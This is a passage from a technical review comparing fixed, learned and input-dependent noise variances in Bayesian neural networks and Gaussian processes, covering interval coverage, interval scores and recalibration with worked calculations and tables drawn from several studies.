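The widths are hard to reconcile with this rule. If the output variance is v, an interval that includes the noise must be at least 3.92√(0.2v) wide, so the width of 1.34 with all the genes means v is at most 0.59. Every method in the ten-component experiment had a mean squared error above 0.59. If the outputs had the same scale in both experiments, predicting the average output would have been more accurate than any of those methods. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of that average would have been at most 3.0 wide, narrower than the learned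 intervals in either experiment.

The scale may have changed between the experiments, or the fixed intervals may have left out part of the noise. In either case, the coverage figures are weaker evidence for learning σ² than they appear.

### The curve simulation

Monemi and colleagues also simulated data from

y = x + 2 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 2 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 0.02).

The simulation used 800 training points and 200 test points, and was repeated ten times. This time the fixed σ² was the training error of an ordinary network. The box plots show lower prediction errors and higher coverage with the learned noise variance than with the fixed one.

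This simulation provides little evidence about small datasets or constant noise. Because ε is inside the sine terms, its effect on y depends on x. If 0.02 is the variance of ε, the standard deviation of y is about 2.6 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 0.5, so no single σ² is right at both inputs. The training inputs run from −0.1 to 0.6 and the test inputs from −0.25 to 0.85, so about 36% of the test points fall outside the training range.

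With 800 points, the average noise variance can be estimated to within about 5%, and the training error of an ordinary network should be close to this variance. The learned and fixed values of σ² should therefore have been similar. The difference in coverage may be due more to how the two networks behaved beyond the training range.

### Known and unknown noise with 32 measurements

Learning the noise variance is much less likely to improve on a fixed value that is exactly right. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning*, Psaros, Meng and colleagues (2022) fitted networks to 32 evenly spaced measurements of a function with a jump at x = 0. None of the measurements were within 0.2 of the jump, and the noise was constant, with σ = 0.1. The networks used this value in one experiment and had to learn it in the other.

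The second experiment also learned the variance of the weight prior, which the first had fixed at 1, so it doesn't isolate the effect of σ. The results below are for test inputs within the training range. Calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between stated and observed proportions over all levels (lower is better), and predictive density is the average density at the test observations (higher is better).

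| Inference | Calibration error, known σ | Calibration error, learned σ | Predictive density, known σ | Predictive density, learned σ | Learned σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.072 | 0.061 | 2.26 | 1.87 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.088 | 0.110 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.071 | 0.083 | 2.10 | 1.62 | 0.14 |

Calibration error fell only for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, by 0.011, which is probably too small to be meaningful. The same method's calibration error fell by more, from 0.072 to 0.039, when Psaros and colleagues kept σ known but used 16 measurements instead of 32.

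They don't report coverage, but one can estimate it. For Gaussian predictions with standard deviation s and errors with root-mean-square size e, the average predictive density is 1/√(2π(s² + e²)). Solving for s reproduces the interval widths that they report for known noise to within about 5%. For learned noise, it gives these approximate results for 95% intervals:

| Inference | Width needed, learned σ | Width, known σ | Width, learned σ | Coverage, known σ | Coverage, learned σ |
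|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 92% | 99% |
| Mean-field variational | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.06 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 95% | over 99% |

Learning the noise variance and the prior changed the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo intervals from slightly too narrow to about 25% too wide. It also worsened the Laplace approximation's intervals, which had been about right.

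The learned σ of 0.15 is larger than the total prediction error, which was about 0.13. An estimate of σ from 32 errors around a known curve would have a standard error of about 12%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The learned σ probably includes some of the model's misfit, or the prior pulled it upwards.

The mean-field network recovered σ almost exactly, but its intervals were nearly twice as wide as they needed to be. The extra width came from uncertainty about the function, which an accurate noise estimate can't correct.

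In a second problem, Psaros and colleagues combined 87 measurements with a known differential equation. The true σ was 0.05, and the estimates were 0.051 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.052 with mean-field inference and 0.041 with a deep ensemble. The equation restricts which curves are possible, which probably makes noise easier to distinguish from signal. They supplied the true σ for Monte Carlo dropout because learning it didn't give meaningful results.

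### When learning the noise hides a fault

*When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison between a learned σ and the true one. The task is to reconstruct an unknown function, such as the height of the ground along a line, from indirect noisy measurements. The model is linear and builds the function from a small set of basis shapes.

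They then made the true function depart more and more from anything the basis shapes could produce. The measure ρ is the variance of the measurements in the directions that the model can't fit, divided by the true noise variance. With no misfit, ρ is 1. In those directions the model has only σ to account for what it sees, so the estimate becomes

σ̂² ≈ (sum of squared residuals in those directions) / (number of those directions),

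and σ̂ is about √ρ times the true σ. This assumes that the prior variance of the basis coefficients is large compared with the noise. The table gives coverage of nominal 90% intervals, averaged over ten random seeds:

| ρ | Learned σ / true σ | New observations, learned σ | Function, learned σ | Function, true σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| 1.32 | 1.13 | 89% | 55% | 50% |
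| 4.36 | 2.04 | 88% | 40% | 21% |
| 33.85 | 5.63 | 88% | 36% | 7% |
| 306 | 16.99 | 88% | 33% | 2% |

With a learned σ, coverage of new observations hardly changes even when the intervals for the function miss it two thirds of the time, so checking coverage on held-out measurements would not reveal the problem. With σ fixed at its true value, the same check would reveal it, because the 90% prediction intervals would cover only about 57% of new observations at ρ = 4.36, by a rough calculation.

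If the only aim is to predict new measurements, learning σ is the better choice in this example. It also gives slightly better function coverage than using the true σ, but only because the intervals are wider, and the coverage is still poor. Neither learning σ nor fixing it at its true value corrects the model. A Gaussian process prior that wasn't limited to the basis shapes kept function coverage between 92% and 99% throughout.

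At the same ρ, function coverage was lower with 200 measurements than with 25 because the intervals narrowed around the wrong function.

Grozavescu and Girolami prove that, once σ has been fitted in this way, the size of the residuals carries no further information about the misfit, but their pattern still does because noise is independent between measurements and misfit usually isn't. At ρ = 1.32, a test based on this pattern detected a misfit concentrated in one direction 81% of the time with only five sets of measurements. The test needs repeated sets from the same instrument, which a laboratory with a single small dataset doesn't have. Independent information about σ, for example from repeated measurements or runs that record only noise, also reveals the misfit.

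### Plug-in estimates and averaging in related studies

Several other studies provide evidence on plug-in estimates, although none of them compares fixed and learned noise directly.

*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) treats only the final layer of a network as uncertain and chooses the noise level by maximising the marginal likelihood. The estimated noise standard deviations for two outputs were 0.051 and 0.17, against true values of 0.05 and 0.2. For the second output, a nominal 95% interval with σ = 0.17 and no function uncertainty would cover about 90% of new observations around the true curve. Adjusting a separate parameter after training considerably improved the predictive density, so a good noise estimate was not enough to get the best predictive density.

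For Gaussian processes, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) reports that choosing the model's parameters on the same data used for prediction worsens coverage, especially with few points. This agrees with Muré's simulations, in which averaging over the length-scales recovered the coverage lost by using plug-in values. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022), however, suggests that averaging may be counterproductive in simple problems and is most useful for kernels with many hyperparameters, where overfitting is harder to detect.

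Xu and colleagues estimate σ² by subtracting the average function variance from the variance of the training residuals, then add the function variance back for prediction. Unless the estimate of σ² reaches its lower limit, the average predictive variance equals the residual variance, whatever the function variance is. Average coverage under this scheme therefore can't show which method has the right function variance.

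### The comparisons side by side

In each pair below, the first figure is for the fixed noise variance and the second for the learned one. Estimates marked ≈ assume Gaussian errors. The last row gives exact values for linear regression with five coefficients, in units of the true predictive standard deviation.

| Comparison | Training points | Fixed value | Inference | Coverage | Width | Interval score |
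|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monemi and colleagues, ten components | 56 | Too small | Mean-field | 80% / 98% | 2.82 / 4.50 | ≈ 7.5 / 4.7 |
| Monemi and colleagues, all genes | 56 | Too small | Mean-field | 72% / 100% | 1.34 / 3.84 | ≈ 4.7 / 3.8 |
| Monemi and colleagues, curve | 800 | Training error | Mean-field | Higher when learned | – | – |
| Psaros and colleagues | 32 | True | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ≈ 92% / 99% | 0.45 / ≈ 0.65 | ≈ 0.62 / 0.68 |
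| Psaros and colleagues | 32 | True | Mean-field | ≈ over 99% / over 99% | 1.16 / ≈ 1.06 | ≈ 1.16 / 1.06 |
| Psaros and colleagues | 32 | True | Laplace | ≈ 95% / over 99% | 0.52 / ≈ 0.82 | ≈ 0.61 / 0.82 |
| Grozavescu and Girolami, ρ = 4.36 | About 100 per function | True | Linear model | ≈ 57% / 88% (nominal 90%) | – | – |
| Linear regression | 10 | True | Exact | 95% / 95% | 3.92 / 4.89 | 4.68 / 5.79 |

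Learning the noise variance σ² gave a clearly better score than fixing it when the fixed value was too small. When the fixed value was correct, learning σ² gave a worse score in three of the four comparisons that include a score.

### How good does a fixed value have to be?

One can extend the earlier exact calculation for linear regression to the widths and interval scores of the learned treatments. For ten measurements and five coefficients, in the same units as before:

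| Treatment of σ | Coverage | Mean width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at half the true value | 67% | 1.96 | 8.88 |
| Fixed 30% too small | 83% | 2.74 | 5.86 |
| Fixed at the true value | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| Fixed 50% too large | 99.7% | 5.88 | 5.92 |
| Plug-in, RSS/n | 77.6% | 2.64 | 7.31 |
| Plug-in, RSS/(n − p) | 89.3% | 3.73 | 5.78 |
| Averaging | 95% | 4.89 | 5.79 |

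The case for learning the noise variance is clearest when the fixed value is much too small. Both learned treatments that correct for the fitted coefficients score far better than fixing σ at half its true value. The riboflavin results fit this pattern, although a larger fixed value might have done even better there.

Fixing σ works better than averaging over it if the fixed value is about right. With ten measurements, a fixed σ between about 0.7 and 1.45 times the true value gives a better interval score. A laboratory with a reasonable set of repeated measurements can often estimate σ that accurately. With 50 measurements and five coefficients, the range shrinks to about 10% either side of the true value, because σ can then be estimated well from the data. These ranges would probably be wider for a flexible network, which leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

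If the fixed noise variance is too large, learning it should lower the coverage of 95% intervals from nearly 100% towards 95%. This can look like a loss if coverage is the only measure, so the width and the score matter more. The comparisons above include no network whose fixed noise variance was known to be too large. The nearest evidence is a Gaussian process that Adlam and colleagues fitted with ten times the true σ, but they didn't measure its coverage.

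Removing the bias from a plug-in estimate improves both coverage and the interval score more than averaging does here. Replacing RSS/n with RSS/(n − p) improves the score from 7.31 to 5.78. Averaging then leaves the score essentially unchanged, because the added penalty for wider intervals offsets the reduced penalty for misses. Averaging is still the better choice for a user who needs the stated coverage. None of the studies above made this comparison for a network with everything else equal.

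### An experiment that would separate the effects

A useful experiment would use a known true function and vary only how the model treats σ. Staber and Da Veiga's design, with 500 training sets for each problem, is a good starting point. They kept the noise known, so varying the model's treatment of it would be new.

1. Use one small network, with the same fixed weight prior throughout. Generate 500 training sets of 20, 50 and 100 points for each of two problems. In the first, draw the function and σ from the model's own prior. In the second, use one function that is rougher than the prior expects, and leave a gap in the training inputs.

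2. Fit every training set with σ fixed at 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.5 times its true value.

3. Fit it again with σ² learned in three ways: the mean squared training residual, full averaging, and a plug-in value equal to the posterior mean of σ² from the averaging run. The last two differ only in whether they allow for uncertainty about σ².

4. Separate the two roles of σ with two crossed versions. One fits the weights with the true σ but uses the learned σ for the width of the interval. The other does the reverse.

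5. Use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo first, because its errors are easiest to check. Then repeat everything with mean-field inference.

The experiment doesn't need simulated test observations. If an interval runs from L to U, its exact coverage at input x∗ is

Φ((U − f(x∗))/σ) − Φ((L − f(x∗))/σ).

If coverage has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across training sets, the average over 500 sets has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Differences between treatments should be even more precise because all treatments use the same training sets. The experiment should also record the interval score and the coverage of the function, with separate values for the region near the data and the gap.

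The nine versions, three sizes and two problems require 27,000 fits for each inference method. At a minute per fit, they would take 450 hours on one processor core, or about 14 hours on 32 cores.

The version with the true σ is the most informative reference. If its coverage is below 95%, the cause is the prior or the approximation to the posterior. If a learned σ then brings coverage closer to 95%, it is compensating for that error, and coverage in the gap should remain too low. The crossed versions would show whether a learned σ helps by improving the curve or only by widening the interval, which can't be determined from the riboflavin experiments.

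## Letting the noise vary with the input

The models in the previous section use one noise variance σ² for every input. Many measurements are noisier in some conditions than in others, so no single value is right for all of them. A model can instead learn a variance function σ²(x), which makes the noise heteroscedastic, meaning that it varies with the input. When data are scarce, this is much harder than learning one number, because the same few points have to determine both the mean and the variance as functions of the input.

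### What a constant variance gets wrong

An earlier example had a noise standard deviation of 0.1 for half of the inputs and 0.3 for the other half. If the model knows the true curve and has plenty of data, the most likely constant σ is 0.224, the square root of the average variance. The table compares this value with a constant chosen to give 95% coverage on average, and with the correct σ in each half.

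| Assumed σ | 95% interval, quiet half | 95% interval, noisy half | Average coverage, 95% intervals | Average coverage, 50% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.224 everywhere | ± 0.44, covers 100% | ± 0.44, covers 86% | 93% | 63% | 1.26 |
| 0.252 everywhere | ± 0.49, covers 100% | ± 0.49, covers 90% | 95% | 67% | 1.24 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | ± 0.20, covers 95% | ± 0.59, covers 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.94 |

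With σ = 0.252, the intervals are 2.5 times too wide in the quiet half and too narrow in the noisy half. Average coverage at the 95% level would not show this, but coverage at the 50% level would, because the 50% intervals contain 67% of new observations.

### Networks that output a mean and a variance

In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a network with two outputs for each input, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one observation y is, up to a constant,

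L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

Its gradients are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

The second gradient is zero when σ² equals the squared residual, so each data point moves the variance at its input towards its squared residual. If the curve passes exactly through the point, that residual is zero and the gradient becomes 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so gradient descent keeps lowering σ², faster as σ² shrinks, and the loss falls without limit. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that the loss for a single data point has no stationary point, because the first gradient is zero only if μ = y, and the second is then positive.

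The first gradient has σ² in the denominator, so a point with a large assumed variance has little effect on the mean. This is correct if the point is noisy, but early in training, a large residual may only mean that the network hasn't learned the curve there yet.

Suppose the network misses point A by 0.1 and point B by 1, and the variances have adjusted to match the squared residuals, 0.01 and 1. The gradient for the mean is 0.1/0.01 = 10 at A and 1/1 = 1 at B. B therefore has a tenth as much influence as A, whereas with squared-error loss it would have ten times as much. If further training reduces both the residual and σ at A to 0.001, the gradient there rises to 1,000 while B's is still 1.

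If the true noise standard deviation is 0.2 at both points, the interval at A is too narrow and the interval at B is too wide. The interval at A is ± 0.002 and would contain a repeat measurement about 0.6% of the time. The same narrowing explains the near-zero coverage of the single network in Zhan and colleagues' comparison. The interval at B is ± 1.96 because the model treats an error in the curve as noise.

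*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this failure on a very easy problem, a sine wave of height 0.4 with constant noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates, the network had still not fitted part of the wave. A network trained with squared error fitted it in about 100,000.

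This second problem does not always appear in practice. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that most mean-variance networks fitted the mean well if training continued until the mean had converged. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood on validation data. The predicted variances did shrink almost to zero, but they often still ranked the inputs correctly from least to most noisy.

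### Penalties on both outputs

A penalty on large weights can prevent the collapse, but it has to apply to both functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove for an idealised model that the loss is still unbounded below if the penalty covers only the mean or only the variance. When both penalties are positive, the fit depends heavily on their sizes. Some settings make the mean pass through nearly every point, while others flatten it, so that the model fits almost all the variation as noise. The range of settings between these extremes is fairly narrow, and the fit changes sharply at some of its edges. Repeated runs at the same setting can also differ considerably.

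The learned σ can depend heavily on the penalty's strength, c. If the network fits a single point exactly and the penalty is c(log σ²)², the total loss is lowest at log σ² = −1/(4c), so σ is 0.29 when c = 0.1 but 0.000004 when c = 0.01.

Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce the search from two penalty strengths to one, which helps, but choosing even one requires held-out data, and a laboratory with 50 data points has few to spare.

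### Reweighting the likelihood

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treat this factor as a constant when calculating gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. In the two-point example, β = 0.5 makes the gradients at A and B equal. Seitzer and colleagues recommend this value as a starting point.

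Reweighting helps the mean but doesn't stop the variance from collapsing. An exactly fitted point still has a positive gradient for σ² at every β, so its variance falls towards zero.

### A distribution over the variance

*Variational Variance* gives the precision 1/σ² at each input its own gamma distribution, whose shape and rate the network outputs. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty for the distance between this distribution and a prior. Where the network fits a point exactly, the log-likelihood grows only logarithmically with the precision, while the penalty grows linearly, so the variance settles at a positive value.

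If the prior is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the best variance estimate at an input with repeated measurements is

(2b + mean squared residual) / (2a + 1).

The estimate doesn't depend on the number of measurements. Each observation adds its own penalty, so more data never outweigh the prior, as *Variational Variance* points out. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.18, which centres the prior on σ = 0.3. If the true σ is 0.1, the estimate stays near 0.27 however many repeats there are, and the 95% interval is ± 0.70 when ± 0.20 would be enough. If the true σ is 0.6, the interval is ± 0.98 and covers only 90% of new measurements.

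Learning the prior's parameters during training reduces this problem. Seitzer and colleagues tested one version with a fixed mixture of gamma priors and another with a learned mixture. The results below are for their two small, single-output datasets. Higher log-likelihoods are better.

| Training method | Concrete (1,030 points), log-likelihood | Concrete, error | Yacht (308 points), log-likelihood | Yacht, error |
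|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | −3.25 | 6.08 | −2.86 | 1.22 |
| Reweighted, β = 0.5 | −3.29 | 5.61 | −2.47 | 2.35 |
| Variational, fixed prior | −3.14 | 5.21 | −2.65 | 1.66 |
| Variational, learned prior | −2.99 | 5.17 | −0.98 | 0.65 |
| Squared error, constant noise | ≈ −3.02 | 4.96 | ≈ −1.17 | 0.78 |

Seitzer and colleagues didn't report a likelihood for constant noise. The last row estimates it by assuming Gaussian errors with a standard deviation equal to the test error, which slightly favors constant noise because it uses the test data. Even so, constant noise beats both the plain and the reweighted likelihood on both datasets. Only the variational method with a learned prior does better, and its lead is smaller than the spread between data splits. Training with squared error was also the most accurate method, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on all 12 datasets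 in the study.

### Fitting the mean, the variance and the Bayesian network in turn

The cooperative method avoids learning the mean and the variance at the same time.

1. Train an ordinary network for the mean, with constant noise.
2. Hold the mean fixed and train a second network on the squared residuals. If the errors are Gaussian with variance s², a squared residual has a gamma distribution with shape ½ and rate 1/(2s²). The network outputs a shape and a rate, and their ratio is the variance estimate.
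3. Hold the variance fixed and fit a Bayesian network, which updates the mean and adds function uncertainty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the round with the highest estimated marginal likelihood. Two rounds were enough on every dataset.

Step 3 plugs in the estimated function σ²(x) as if it were known. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that the best variance estimate at an input equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the fitted mean there, so it is too high wherever the mean is wrong. The proof assumes a fresh observation, but step 2 uses training residuals, so the estimate can instead be too low.

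The comparison below uses ensembles. In each pair, the first figure is for networks that learned the mean and variance together, and the second is for the cooperative method.

| Dataset | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 506 points | −2.71 / −2.54 | 93.4% / 94.4% | 13.97 / 12.27 |
| Energy, 768 points | −0.85 / −0.90 | 94.4% / 95.3% | 2.51 / 2.60 |
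| Concrete, 1,030 points | −3.01 / −2.88 | 92.9% / 93.3% | 18.85 / 17.24 |

The coverages are similar because the researchers rescaled every method's variance to cover 95% of a validation set. Width and log-likelihood are more informative, and the cooperative method does better on both for two of the three datasets. Its log-likelihood on Boston and Concrete is also 0.11 to 0.13 better than the estimate above gives for constant noise at the same accuracy. Some of that gain may come from function uncertainty, which also varies between inputs.

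Yacht, the smallest dataset, is an exception. Joint training achieved a better log-likelihood with ensembles, dropout and Langevin sampling, although its predictions were less accurate. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* attributes this to overfitted noise estimates.

### Estimating the variance from held-out points

Jordahn and colleagues also fit the mean first, but they estimate the variance on held-out data, where overfitting cannot make the mean network's residuals artificially small. They model the variance as a simple function of a weighted sum of the trained network's internal features. On California house prices, the negative log-likelihood was 0.66 for constant noise, 0.52 for this method and 0.43 for the reweighted likelihood, with standard errors of about 0.01. The other methods also used the held-out data, to set the overall scale of their variances.

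On one molecular property, 200 held-out molecules were enough for the method to beat networks trained to predict the mean and variance together. But the mean network had already learned from roughly 100,000 molecules, which removed almost all of the difficulty of separating signal from noise. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network made the results worse or more sensitive to tuning.

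### Gaussian processes with a second process for the noise

A heteroscedastic Gaussian process models the function with one Gaussian process and the logarithm of the noise variance with another. The matrix σ²I in the prediction formulas becomes a diagonal matrix with a separate variance for each measurement. The second process makes these variances change smoothly with the input, so each one is estimated partly from nearby measurements.

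The variances no longer have a closed-form posterior. Goldberg and colleagues, who proposed the model in 1998, updated them one at a time, and this was barely feasible with 100 measurements. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2026), in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, update them all together:

1. Draw a new set of log variances from the prior.
2. Choose a random angle γ, and form the current set times cos γ plus the new set times sin γ.
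3. Accept this combination if its likelihood passes a random threshold. Otherwise narrow the range of angles towards the current set and try again.

The chain always moves eventually, which makes averaging over the variance function practical. Patil and colleagues compared this averaging with using the single most probable variance function on a standard set of motorcycle crash measurements. Averaging gave a smoother noise curve and generally wider error bars. Averaging over a constant noise variance also tends to widen error bars.

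Stochastic kriging calculates a separate variance at each input and requires at least ten repeated measurements per input. With 100 measurements, there are at most ten distinct inputs from which to learn the curve.

Without repeats, the noise variance has to be estimated from the residuals. In *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026) alternate between fitting the mean and smoothing the logarithms of the squared residuals. The logarithm of a squared standard Gaussian averages −1.27, so they add 1.27 to each value to remove the bias. They also add a small amount to each squared residual before taking the logarithm, because a point almost on the fitted curve would otherwise have an extremely negative value. In their simulations, this method gave better calibrated intervals than assuming constant noise, with similar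 accuracy for the mean.

Their method is meant for large datasets, since a few residuals give only a rough estimate of the noise variance. The logarithm of a squared Gaussian residual has a standard deviation of 2.2. Averaging that logarithm over ten neighbouring residuals leaves a standard error of 0.7, which corresponds to a factor of two in the variance.

### When the form of the noise is known

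A variance function doesn't have to be flexible. Crossley and Baker (2026), in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics*, studied growing populations and assumed that the noise standard deviation follows a power law in the population density u:

σ(u) = σ₀ |u|^α.

Here α = 0 means constant noise, and α = 1 means noise proportional to the population. One network represents the population over time and another represents the growth law. Training fits both networks, σ₀ and α together, while penalising violations of the growth equation.

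The simulations covered three growth laws at 26 time points, with ten replicate datasets for each. Training used 60% of the data. The estimates of σ₀ and α were close to the true values. About 68% of observations fell within one predicted standard deviation and about 95% within two. The simulated noise followed exactly the power law that the model assumed, which made good coverage easier to achieve.

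Crossley and Baker also tried fitting the population curve first and then estimating the power law from the residuals. The resulting noise curves differed systematically from the true ones, and joint training did better. This seems to contradict the cooperative method's results, but the difference is probably due to the number of noise parameters. The power law has only two, so the variance cannot shrink at one point without changing everywhere else, which makes joint training much safer.

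The range of u matters as much as the number of points. The population grows a hundredfold in their logistic example, and if the population curve were known, 26 points would give an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.09. If the population only doubled, the same number of points would give a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to tell constant noise from proportional noise.

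Crossley and Baker then applied the method to coral cover at two reef sites and estimated α as 1.56 and 1.78. They caution that data without repeated measurements, like those from both sites, are of little use for distinguishing one variance function from another.

### When a small dataset can support a variance function

Repeated measurements are the most direct evidence about varying noise, as they are about constant noise. Suppose a laboratory measures ten inputs twice in each half of the input range, for 40 measurements in total. If the noise were constant, the standard deviations estimated from the two halves would still differ by a factor of more than 1.9 about 5% of the time. With 50 pairs in each half, that factor is 1.3. So 40 measurements can detect a threefold change in the noise standard deviation, but will often miss a twofold one.

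Physical knowledge can replace some of this evidence. If an instrument's error is known to be a fixed percentage of the reading, only that percentage has to be estimated, which is no harder than estimating a constant σ.

Otherwise, the variance function has to earn its place by predicting held-out points better than constant noise does. For two equal groups of inputs, the average gain in log-likelihood and its standard error can be calculated exactly if both models know the curve and their best σ values:

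| Ratio of noise standard deviations | Average gain per point | Standard error, 20 points | Standard error, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With 100 points, either difference would probably be visible. With 20, even the threefold difference is only about two standard errors from zero. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the model has to estimate the variances too.

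There is little direct evidence from datasets with fewer than 100 points. Crossley and Baker report coverage in simulations, but for a noise law of the correct form. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* includes one-dimensional tests with as few as five training points, repeated five times. The cooperative method was more accurate than joint training in these tests. Joint training combined with Langevin sampling gave very large uncertainties with fewer than 30 points. However, the paper reports errors and log-likelihoods for these tests rather than coverage. Zhan and colleagues measured coverage with 30 and 50 training points, but all of their networks had input-dependent noise. None of these studies compares the coverage of constant and input-dependent noise on the same small dataset, so for a laboratory with 50 points and no repeated measurements, constant noise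 or a noise law with one or two parameters is the safer choice.

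## Correcting the intervals after fitting

The fitted intervals can be too narrow or too wide whether the noise variance is constant or depends on the input. To correct them without changing the model, a laboratory can compare the model's predictions with measurements it kept out of the fit. The simplest correction multiplies the width of every interval by the same number.

### One multiplier for every width

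Divide each held-out prediction error by the model's predictive standard deviation. If the model is right, these standardised residuals have a variance of 1. Suppose there are 20 of them:

0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4, 0.5, 0.7, −0.8, 0.9, −1.0, 1.1, −1.2, 1.3, 1.5, −1.6, 1.8, −1.9, 2.1, −2.3, 2.6, −3.1

Dividing each of the 20 errors by its predicted standard deviation gives four ratios larger than 1.96 in size, so the 95% intervals contain only 16 of the 20 measurements. The squared ratios average 2.28. If the errors are Gaussian, the most likely multiplier for the standard deviations is the square root of this average, 1.51. Multiplying the interval widths by 1.51 brings the number of measurements they contain to 19 and widens the interval in the five-network example from ± 0.46 to ± 0.70.

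With m residuals, the multiplier's standard error is about 1/√(2m) of its value, or 16% for the 20 residuals here. A 95% confidence interval for the right multiplier runs from 1.15 to 2.18. Intervals that use 1.51 would cover 99% of new observations if the right value were 1.15, and 83% if it were 2.18. Averaged over many sets of 20 residuals, coverage is 93.6%. Replacing 1.96 with the Student-t multiplier for 20 degrees of freedom, 2.09, raises the average to 95%.

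Twenty held-out points are a lot to give up when there are only 50. For a Gaussian process, leave-one-out residuals avoid the loss and need no refitting. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, uses the standard formulas for them. With C = K + σ²I, the standardised residual at point i is

[C⁻¹y]ᵢ / √[C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

These residuals tend to be slightly too small if the modeller learned the hyperparameters from all the points, including point i.

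### Two tests of recalibration

Psaros and colleagues fitted nine methods to 32 measurements of the function with a jump, using the known noise variance, and then recalibrated them. They compared a single multiplier with two more flexible corrections. One relabels the predicted quantiles, so if 30% of the calibration points lie below the model's 20% quantile, that quantile becomes the 30% quantile. The other replaces the Gaussian with the observed distribution of standardised residuals.

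Recalibrating on even 2 to 14 separate points could reduce the calibration error a good deal, mostly for methods that started out badly calibrated. Recalibrating on the training points usually increased the error. The table shows the calibration error before and after recalibration for five of the methods. "Outside" includes the gap around the jump and both ends of the input range.

| Method | Inside the training range | Outside it |
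|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.072 / 0.067 | 0.287 / 0.258 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.088 / 0.038 | 0.128 / 0.114 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.083 / 0.065 | 0.357 / 0.317 |
| Langevin dynamics | 0.155 / 0.064 | 0.173 / 0.243 |
| SWAG | 0.136 / 0.057 | 0.220 / 0.270 |

Recalibration greatly improved the intervals from Langevin dynamics and SWAG inside the training range but made them worse outside it. The intervals inside the range had been nearly three times too wide, so recalibration narrowed them everywhere, including outside the range, where the predictions were much less accurate. This large initial error also helps explain why so few calibration points were enough to help. A multiplier estimated from two residuals has a standard error of about 50%, which is tolerable when intervals are three times too wide but too imprecise to correct intervals that are 10% too narrow.

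The choice of inference method also still mattered after recalibration. When the networks had to learn the noise variance, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the lowest calibration error inside the range, even after Psaros and colleagues recalibrated the mean-field and Laplace networks.

A recent application shows that learned noise may need correcting even with plenty of data. In *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks*, Caterino, Demianski and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,701 supernova light curves to predict distance from redshift, then used it to calibrate the distances of gamma-ray bursts. The network learned an input-dependent variance, and dropout supplied the function uncertainty. They trained on 70% of the data, fitted one multiplier on 15% and tested on the rest.

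The area between the calibration curve and the diagonal fell from 0.09 to 0.02, and the mean predictive variance fell from 0.264 to 0.126. The original standard deviations were therefore roughly 45% too large. Caterino and colleagues left the nearest supernovae out of the calibration and test sets because they are numerous and the gamma-ray bursts are much further away. This was sensible, since a multiplier is only right for inputs similar to those used to fit it.

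### Changing the hyperparameters to reach the right coverage

Another way to correct the intervals is to use a Gaussian process. In *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method*, Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier (2021) first estimate the noise variance, then hold it fixed while they adjust the signal variance s² and the length-scales until leave-one-out coverage reaches its target.

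1. Fit s² and the length-scales as usual, by maximum likelihood or by minimising the squared leave-one-out error.
2. Take the upper limit of a 90% interval, which should lie above 95% of observations. Calculate the share of measurements that lie below their leave-one-out upper limits.
3. Multiply all the length-scales by a common factor λ, and find the smallest s² that brings this share to 95%.
4. Repeat for many values of λ. Keep the one whose Gaussian distribution is closest to the original in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
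5. Do the same for the lower limit, which gives a second model.

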